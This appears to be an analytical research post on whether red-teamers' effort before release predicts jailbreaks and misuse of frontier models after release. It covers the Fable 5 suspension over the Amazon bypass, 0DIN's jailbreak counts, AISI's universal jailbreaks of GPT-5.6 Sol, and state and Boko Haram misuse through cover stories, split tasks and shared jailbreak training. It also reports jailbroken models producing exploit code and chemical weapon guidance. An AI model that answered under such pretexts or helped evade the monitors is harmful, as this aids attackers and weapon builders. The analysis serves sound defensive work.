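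Clymer and colleagues average many such runs and plot the yearly risk. After the jailbreak appears, the risk climbs gradually towards a higher level because misusers need time to finish their projects. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that responds within one month has two months to spare.

They acknowledge that this margin comes from the settings and call the choice of one month arbitrary. In the worked example, a novice who started on the day of publication and worked through the weekends would have all 100 answers in 20 days, so a developer that used its full month would be too late. The simulation also assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't prompt more people to try. If it did, the risk would rise faster.

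The method does not work against fast harms. If a project needs ten answers over two days, the misuser can finish before the developer confirms a problem, and restricting access afterwards does not take back the answers. Even for a long project, a misuser might get a detailed plan on the first day and carry it out without further help. Clymer and colleagues leave fast threats as an open problem and say their argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm.

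### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the uplift model's assumptions are false, but they believe a developer can still choose inputs so that the result overstates the risk.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| A novice needs at least two weeks to succeed | A more capable AI model could do more of the work and shorten the project |
| The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly | News of a jailbreak or of a successful attack could inspire others |
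| Attempts are independent | One published jailbreak helps everyone |
| The AI model affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes | Money, practical skill and fear of arrest also matter |
| Misusers ask the same questions in the same order as they would without safeguards | They could ask only for what they cannot find elsewhere |
| Misusers want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more | They could collect answers quickly while a jailbreak works |

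Treating time as the only barrier can make the estimated risk too high or too low. Projects can fail no matter how long people work on them. In a trial with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model without safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet, but every participant made critical errors. If only one in 100 people who got all their answers succeeded, every share in the worked example would be 100 times smaller. The trial can't provide that success rate, because a plan's score is not the probability of carrying it out.

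The uplift model also counts an account ban only as lost time. But the hypothetical developer reports the worst cases to the police, which could end an attempt or deter people from starting one. In this respect, the model underestimates how much safeguards reduce risk.

It may overrate them when software searches for the jailbreak. If someone else has already built an automated attack like the $330 one described earlier, running it takes little of a misuser's own time and is well within the novice's $30,000. To account for such attacks, a developer would have to estimate how much money misusers are willing to spend as well as how much time.

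People's willingness to spend time or money also depends on what they expect to gain. In RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, an analysis of how to keep dangerous AI capabilities from people who would misuse them, actors weigh the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more of them find the capability worth acquiring. A more capable AI model could therefore increase the number of attempts, by attracting people who would not have tried before, as well as the chance that each attempt succeeds. Clymer and colleagues instead keep the number of attempts fixed.

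Converting red-teamers' times into novices' times is just as difficult. A cautious developer uses the red-teamers' time unchanged, but in the worked example the safeguard then appears to have almost no effect, because seven hours reduces the share who finish by only 3%. If novices need 20 times as long, or 140 hours, the share falls from 51% to 29%. The developer therefore has a strong incentive to argue that novices are much slower.

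Novices may not behave like slower experts. Suppose nine out of ten can never break the safeguard, and the tenth finds a working jailbreak online within an hour. About 5% of novices would then finish. No single multiple of the expert's time describes both groups of novices. Hiring better red-teamers wouldn't help, because the result depends on how many novices know where to look.

Some misusers are not novices. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the report includes five case studies of biological research that could potentially help someone develop a weapon, and the people involved were researchers. This does not show that they wanted to build a weapon, but a trained person who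 did may need far fewer answers than a novice. If a project needs only ten answers, at an hour of evasion each, safeguards reduce the share who finish from 94% to 90%. Clymer and colleagues exclude trained people by having the developer argue that its model adds risk only by helping novices.

### Caution and uncertainty

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. They think an uncertain calculation is generally better than none, but advise caution when a conclusion depends heavily on the model's details. They also warn against too much caution, because a developer that keeps overstating the risk will "cry wolf" and burden itself for no benefit.

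If a developer doubles each of six quantities to be cautious and then multiplies them together, the result is 64 times too high, and the developer might have to withdraw a useful model that was well below the threshold. But using central estimates for all six offers no protection if one of them is badly wrong, and there may be no agreed central estimate of how many people will attempt mass murder next year.

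Uncertain models are easiest to defend when a developer uses them to compare safeguards. In the worked example, a safeguard that takes an attacker one hour per answer reduces risk more than one that takes seven hours once, under a wide range of assumptions about how many people try and how much damage they do. It is much harder to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because every input affects the result. A developer would do well to publish results for several plausible sets of inputs, along with the inputs that would change its decision.

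### Developers' risk reports in 2026

Anthropic's Risk Reports follow some of the same reasoning but don't calculate uplift from the effort needed to evade defenses. In May 2025, Anthropic expected that people who wanted to build weapons would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. In February 2026, it described the most likely danger as a misuser who relies on an effective universal jailbreak that anyone can find with an internet search. It rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible.

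Instead of an evasion cost, Anthropic used an estimate of how often such a jailbreak would be available, at most one day in every five to ten. In the worked example, a misuser who gets five answers on one day in five would need 100 days. If misusers give up as readily while waiting as while working, only 3.6% would finish. At one day in ten, about 0.1% would. But at one day in five, a misuser who asks 25 questions each day the jailbreak is available has enough answers to last until the next such day, and can finish in about 20 days. The protection therefore depends on whether misusers can predict what they will need to ask.

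Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for these safeguards that had been publicly available since May 2025, which suggests that its estimate was cautious. However, Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks that testers reported privately. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours, so a developer that fixes jailbreaks more slowly could not claim the same protection.

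Anthropic also acknowledged that it does not know whether a short conversation could give a novice significant help. It expects that misusers who have months to work would benefit much more from repeated help, and points out that its classifiers also try to block short requests. Mowshowitz agrees that sustained help probably raises the risk more, but objects that a misuser may have only one or a few obstacles left, which a single conversation could remove.

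In its August 2026 report, Anthropic multiplied probabilities to estimate the risk from novel weapons made by well-resourced groups, a case where jailbreaks matter less. As Mowshowitz summarises it, Anthropic put the chance that a given group makes an attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that the attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the low figures gives one in 200,000 per group, and the high figures give one in 500, a 400-fold range. Mowshowitz thinks several of the figures are too low, especially the last, because weapons can also escape by accident. An uplift calculation for novices would multiply similarly uncertain numbers.

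The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access, and Anthropic wrote that a misuser could probably have got a job with one of the companies that supplied the contractors. No evasion cost curve would have shown this failure. In the worked example, if getting hired took ten working days, 37% of misusers would still be willing to finish the project, however hard the classifiers were to break.

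Anthropic searched the conversations with another model, had staff read the most suspicious ones, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But it changed its rating for February from very low to low, and said the discovery made other similar gaps more likely. Clymer and colleagues also require the developer to show that its safeguards will stay in place. As evidence, they suggest internal policies and the lack of outsiders able and motivated to remove the safeguards. In Anthropic's case, however, an internal setting had switched off both the classifiers and the logging.

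The gap also shows a weakness in the one-month response period, which begins only when the developer identifies the problem. In a separate incident, contractors used a flaw to access Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biological classifiers blocking requests. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the contractors' route had been open for several weeks, and they could have used it to reach Mythos Preview for about two of those weeks.

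## What effort estimates predicted after release

Developers estimate attacker effort before they release a model, but they can check the estimate only after release, when people they did not choose attack the model. Claude Fable 5 was taken off the market three days after its release because of a reported bypass.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic staff attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

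On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it ended access for everyone. Willison (2026) reports in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that his access ended at 9:59 pm Eastern Time, just over four and a half hours after Anthropic received the order. He timed this with a script that sent the model a message about once a minute.

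Researchers at Amazon found the bypass. Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) reported this the next day, citing the Wall Street Journal, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later confirmed it. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In its first statement, Anthropic had mentioned the vulnerabilities, which it called minor and already known, but not the exploit code. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

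According to Anthropic, the main source on the government's reasoning, the order gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not force the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to some US organisations and wrote of "significant progress" in the negotiations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

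Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, also spotted the flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even the much weaker Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request, also thought other leading models would find the same bugs. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she called the order hasty and misguided.

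These comparisons are good evidence that the reported examples were harmless, but weaker evidence about the method that produced them. A prompt that gets a model to find easy vulnerabilities in one codebase might get it to find harder ones in another, including some that no weaker model could find. Anthropic writes that the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models, but does not describe a test on harder code.

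Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had argued that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour, and that trying would only make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic's figure is evidence against the first part of her argument, at least for this one technique, but the extra false alarms support the second.

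Anthropic also reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both are extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, government testers thought highly of the old safeguards even though the government had forced that version off the market.

### What the hours had predicted

The hours of testing measured the effort spent looking for universal jailbreaks, so they gave no estimate of how soon someone would find a narrow one. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrow jailbreaks were possible, and the Amazon report was consistent with that warning. The report did not show whether Anthropic was right about universal jailbreaks.

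Even for universal jailbreaks, the hours of testing supported only a weak forecast. Anthropic's statement refers to thousands of hours, while CyberScoop reports 1,000. By the earlier bound, 1,000 hours without a break are compatible with a rate as high as one break per 333 hours, and 3,000 hours with one per 1,000. Public use can quickly exceed either total. In Anthropic's 2025 demonstration, participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it in a week. If people spent 10,000 hours attacking Fable 5, even the lower of these two rates would allow an average of ten universal jailbreaks, though the same test results would also be compatible with none for years.

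To turn the hours into a single forecast, a reader also has to decide which break rates were plausible before the test. If all constant rates seemed equally likely, the chance that a safeguard with H clean hours survives another H′ hours is

P(no break) = H / (H + H′).

With 3,000 hours of testing and 10,000 hours of public attacks, this is 23%. With only 1,000 hours of testing, it is 9%. A reader who already had reasons, apart from the testing hours, to think the safeguards were strong would give a higher figure.

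The outcome was better than either figure suggests. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak by 30 June, and FAR.AI found none in the tests it published on 29 July, when Fable 5 had been available for about a month in total. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* cautions that FAR.AI held some attacks back. The safeguards may have been stronger than the hours of attacker effort could show, but perhaps few skilled people tried, or someone succeeded and told nobody.

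### Whether a narrow jailbreak can be serious

The case also shows a limit to the argument for concentrating on universal jailbreaks. That argument works best for weapons projects, which require answers to many different questions. Someone who attacks computer networks may need help with only one kind of task, such as finding vulnerabilities, and can repeat it across many codebases. A bypass that worked only for that task would still be reusable against many targets.

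Anthropic has proposed rating such cases by scoring each jailbreak on four criteria, and is developing the method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

| Criterion | A high score means |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak provides help that existing tools, including weaker models, cannot |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many distinct offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs little skill and few retries to use it |
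| Discoverability | The technique is widely known or easy to obtain |

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on capability gain and breadth. It might score high on ease of weaponization, since it seems to have needed little more than a plain request. Red-teaming hours correspond most closely to discoverability, but they stop predicting it well once someone publishes the method. A safeguard could therefore have a high effort estimate and still have a jailbreak rated severe.

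### Claims of further breaks

0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI systems and sells a scanning tool, also reported breaking Fable 5. It tests new models against its catalogue of known jailbreaks. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 of them worked on Fable 5 on the day of its release. The count was 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7.

Hall does not give the catalogue's size or the requests that 0DIN used, and does not say whether any of the 11 was universal. The suspension cut the test short, so the true number could be higher than 11, and part of the fall from 91 could reflect less testing. Developers can also block known methods one by one, so a falling count is evidence that Anthropic has dealt with old attacks, but much weaker evidence of how much effort it takes to find a new one. Hall attributes the suspension to a viral jailbreak by a researcher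 known as Pliny the Liberator, whereas Anthropic attributes it to the Amazon report.

Anthropic does not mention 0DIN's count in either statement. On 12 June, it described the potential jailbreaks disclosed to it as either entirely benign or minor. On 30 June, it explained that it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that unlocks a request inside the margin gets past the safeguards but gives the attacker little of value. Anthropic believes that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then were of this kind.

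Both accounts could be right, because 11 methods could each unlock something harmless. But Anthropic itself decides what lies inside the margin and has an interest in the answer. 0DIN could settle much of the question by publishing how many requests in each domain its 11 methods unlocked, and whether a weaker model would have answered them.

Outside testers now also need to check which model gave an answer. Since Fable 5's return, when the classifiers block a request, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. A careless tester could count a harmful answer from Opus 4.8 as a jailbreak of Fable 5.

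### GPT-5.6 Sol

The forecast for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was much less favourable, since AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds that AISI's testers had considerable help, none of which a real attacker would have. They could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of the policy, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

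OpenAI also used over 700,000 processor hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. AISI's experts often needed only hours to find one. Used as a measure of the safeguards' strength, the 700,000 hours would have greatly overstated the resistance these experts met.

The automated search did produce a strong jailbreak, and OpenAI's test of it on CyberGym, a set of long cybersecurity tasks, shows how much protection the rest of the system can add. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak tax was under 1%. With blocking turned on, the jailbroken model's success rate was 10.0%, and it fell to 0% after OpenAI improved the safeguards.

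On a long task, a monitor can have this effect even with a small chance of catching the attacker at each step. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, the chance of a catch is the same and independent at each step, and one catch ends the attempt. A chance of about 1.1% per step would cut the success rate from 83% to 10%. On a five-step task, the same monitor would cut it only to about 79%. The 0% also applies to only one attack, and AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

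There is little evidence from after the release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mention a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. They wrote on 3 August, 25 days after the system card, but they don't say when the jailbreak was found, so it may be one that AISI found before the launch.

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
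|---|---|---|
| Release | 9 June 2026, suspended from 12 June to 1 July | July 2026 |
| Universal jailbreaks before release | None in thousands of hours | Found by AISI in every round, often within hours |
| First break reported after release | 11 catalogued methods on the first day, by 0DIN's count | Not clear |
| Universal jailbreaks reported after release | None known to Anthropic by 30 June | One mentioned by 3 August, possibly found before release |
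| FAR.AI's tests, published on 29 July | None found | None found |

AISI tested both models before launch and found universal jailbreaks only in GPT-5.6, while FAR.AI's later tests could not distinguish the two. AISI's results might therefore better predict which model a skilled attacker would jailbreak first. However, OpenAI may have given AISI more help than Anthropic did.

The longest follow-up is for the safeguard in Anthropic's public demonstration of February 2025. AISI published its $330 automated attack on that safeguard a year later, and the hours people had spent attacking it by hand did not predict this result.

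### Cheaper routes than a universal jailbreak

People who want to misuse a model can use any method that gets them the help they need, whether or not it meets a tester's success criterion. The easiest method may be to give the model a false reason for the request.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that a few of the attacks succeeded. The operators split the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own and claimed to be a security company doing defensive tests. Such a group could presumably have put thousands of hours of expert work into finding a universal jailbreak, but a cover story was enough. Anthropic has since introduced much stricter cyber safeguards on Fable 5, so the same approach might now fail.

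Copying someone else's method also takes little effort. FAR.AI estimates that about 15 minutes of searching could be enough to find the building blocks of some jailbreaks that worked in its tests.

The most detailed evidence about an organised group comes from Antonia Juelich, a University of Cambridge researcher who studied how the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram uses AI. She conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Both of the group's factions had set up AI units, which used chatbots for attack planning, explosives and weapons maintenance.

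According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, former members of the faction aligned with Islamic State described repeated training sessions by foreign operatives between 2023 and 2025. The trainers brought laptops and taught commanders how to write prompts and jailbreak models, so members did not have to find their own ways past the safeguards. About 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one of the sessions.

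Training lowers the effort per person. If a trainer spends 40 hours finding a method and teaches it to 40 people in a two-hour class, each participant spends two hours, and each one's share of the search is one hour. Most deterrence calculations that assumed every member had to spend the full 40 hours would be wrong for such a group. Juelich also found that AI skills spread through the same contacts that had long spread knowledge of weapons and drones, so the group already had a way to share jailbreaks.

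Her findings are limited as evidence about current safeguards. They rest on the memories of former members, who described training that took place before the release of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as writing that users "successfully circumvented some safeguards", but the passage doesn't show how long that took or which safeguards held. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), AI may so far have increased the group's abilities only in attack planning and troubleshooting.

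Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that some of the people she interviewed said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons. But that willingness does not show that a chatbot would have brought the group close to having such a weapon. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* warns that many claims in this area rest on worst-case speculation. It predicts that terrorist groups will rely mostly on commercial and open-source models, and that the effects will be cumulative rather than revolutionary.

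### Moving to another model

If several models can do what a misuser needs, the effort that matters is the lowest among them:

effort = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ),

where each c is the effort needed to break one sufficiently capable model. Raising any of the other figures changes nothing. FAR.AI reports that Grok 4.5 broke for under $300 in at least one domain, so an attacker who needed help there, and whom Grok could help, would have little reason to struggle with Fable 5.

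Boko Haram's members used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, so they had alternatives when one chatbot refused. Legitimate users switch too. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes a developer, Anil Madhavapeddy, who had fixed a software security flaw and wanted to see whether an AI model could exploit it. Fable 5 refused, but DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the exploit in under a minute from a vague description.

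That example suggests a refusal can delay a user only briefly, though it concerns a single flaw that was evidently easy to exploit. For harder work, the alternatives may be too weak. Anthropic and OpenAI rely on this difference in capability. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and Codex retry on a less capable model. Both companies accept that people will get some help from a weaker model, and reserve their strictest safeguards for what only their strongest models can do.

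Nobody could use Fable 5 for almost three weeks while it was suspended, which accidentally tested whether attackers would switch to other models. Moussouris argues, in comments published by Luta Security, that attackers carried on with GPT-5.5 and other capable models, but she gives no measurements. Other developers could check whether suspicious requests rose during those weeks, although few attackers can have come to depend on Fable 5 in the three days it had been available.

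### What raises the effort after release

A red team usually attacks with accounts that stay open, while a misuser has to avoid attention throughout a project. OpenAI looks for dangerous patterns across conversations, which makes it harder to hide a project by dividing it into small requests. When an account reaches a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it, block more of its requests, restrict its access to cyber or biological help, or ban it. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can label requests by user, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the company's other users.

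On a set of difficult examples, the monitor caught 80.6% of the high-risk cyber activity and 94.8% of the biological activity. If its misses were independent, the chance of it missing five cyber requests in a row would be about 0.03%. But an attacker who finds a style of request that the monitor misses can keep using it, so the real chance could be much higher.

Identity checks require a different kind of effort from attackers. OpenAI reserves its most sensitive cyber help for people and organisations that have verified who they are, and individual members must also turn on extra account security. An attacker would need to pass verification fraudulently or take over a trusted account, and skill at writing prompts would not help with either. Hours of red-teaming through a test account would not measure this barrier.

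OpenAI says its cyber safeguards are mainly meant to stop broad, indiscriminate attacks on poorly defended targets by moderately skilled individuals and small groups with few resources. A long measured time to a jailbreak could be good evidence that the safeguards meet that aim, but little evidence of whether they would stop a state.

Anthropic keeps data on Fable 5's use for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks after they happen, a policy it says has hurt it with customers. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It promises to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

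Published response times are few and measure different things.

| Case | Time | What the time includes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon bypass of Fable 5 | 18 days from suspension to the announced return | A new classifier and negotiations with the government, with the model offline |
| GPT-5.6, private red teams | At most 36 days, from first access on 3 June to the system card | Repeated testing and fixes for all their findings |
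| State-linked attacks using Claude | About ten days | Mapping the operation and banning accounts as Anthropic found them |
| Universal jailbreak reported to xAI in October 2025 | No reply except an automated one by August 2026 | No known fix |

None of these cleanly measures how long a jailbreak stays useful to a misuser. Measuring that would require developers to publish when each jailbreak first worked, when they learned of it, and when it stopped working.

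### Obstacles to reporting a jailbreak

The last case in the table comes from Barton-Cooper. He emailed xAI screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. If xAI did not act on the report, the jailbreak may have kept working, and anyone who learned of it could have used it without repeating his search.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. To report jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, researchers must be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability-reporting programmes.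 Google instead offers feedback buttons in its products, but users cannot describe a method through them.

The agreements have a sensible purpose, since publishing a jailbreak before the developer fixes it would help people misuse the model. But they don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic could fix Claude while the same method still worked on the other model, and an attacker would only have to switch.

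Since the suspension, Anthropic has opened a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why cyber jailbreaks get this treatment and biological ones do not. The timing makes that plausible, but another reason may be that publishing a biological jailbreak could do damage that is harder to reverse.

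Google says it has no such programme because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The Amazon case partly supports them, because Anthropic blocked the reported technique within 18 days. The GPT-5.6 case supports Google, because AISI kept finding new jailbreaks as OpenAI dealt with the old ones.

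Even when a developer listens to a report, it usually decides for itself how serious the problem is. Gleave, whose organisation tests models for several developers, says these developers dispute its severity ratings, set their own timetables for fixes and do not promise to act. He and Barton-Cooper want an independent clearinghouse to grade reports, notify every affected company at once, and publish the number of jailbreaks and the time to fix them for each model. Software security has had a body of this kind, CERT/CC, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, though developers can still choose not to respond.

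### The missing link to real misuse

No public dataset appears to link the effort testers measured before a release to later misuse by real actors. The available evidence consists of separate cases and varies greatly by type of actor.

| Actor | What public cases show | What the effort before release can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Little about how long they try or when they give up | Possibly a lot, if no method is public and every alternative model is too weak |
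| Organised group | Boko Haram's members learned from trainers and used several chatbots | Less, because one person's work can serve many |
| State | One group got past Claude's safeguards with a cover story and divided tasks | Very little, because a state can pay for far more than the measured effort or use its own models |

Developers most often design their safeguards to stop lone novices, but the public cases show the least about this group. A novice who tries a few prompts and gives up leaves no incident to report, so most of the safeguards' successes don't appear in those cases.

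Developers already hold much of the data that a proper comparison would need. For each version of a model, they could publish the hours and results of testing and, after release, the number of confirmed misuse cases per million users. They would also have to state whether each misuser used a universal jailbreak, a narrow one, or a false pretext, or didn't need to get past the safeguards at all. However, a company with better monitoring will detect more cases, which could make its model appear less secure than others.

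Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would be a reasonable first comparison. They came out a month apart, and AISI tested both before release with very different results. If expert effort predicts misuse, people should have misused GPT-5.6 Sol more often for tasks that both models can do, after adjusting for the number of users and the quality of each company's monitoring. Neither company has published the misuse counts needed to check this.
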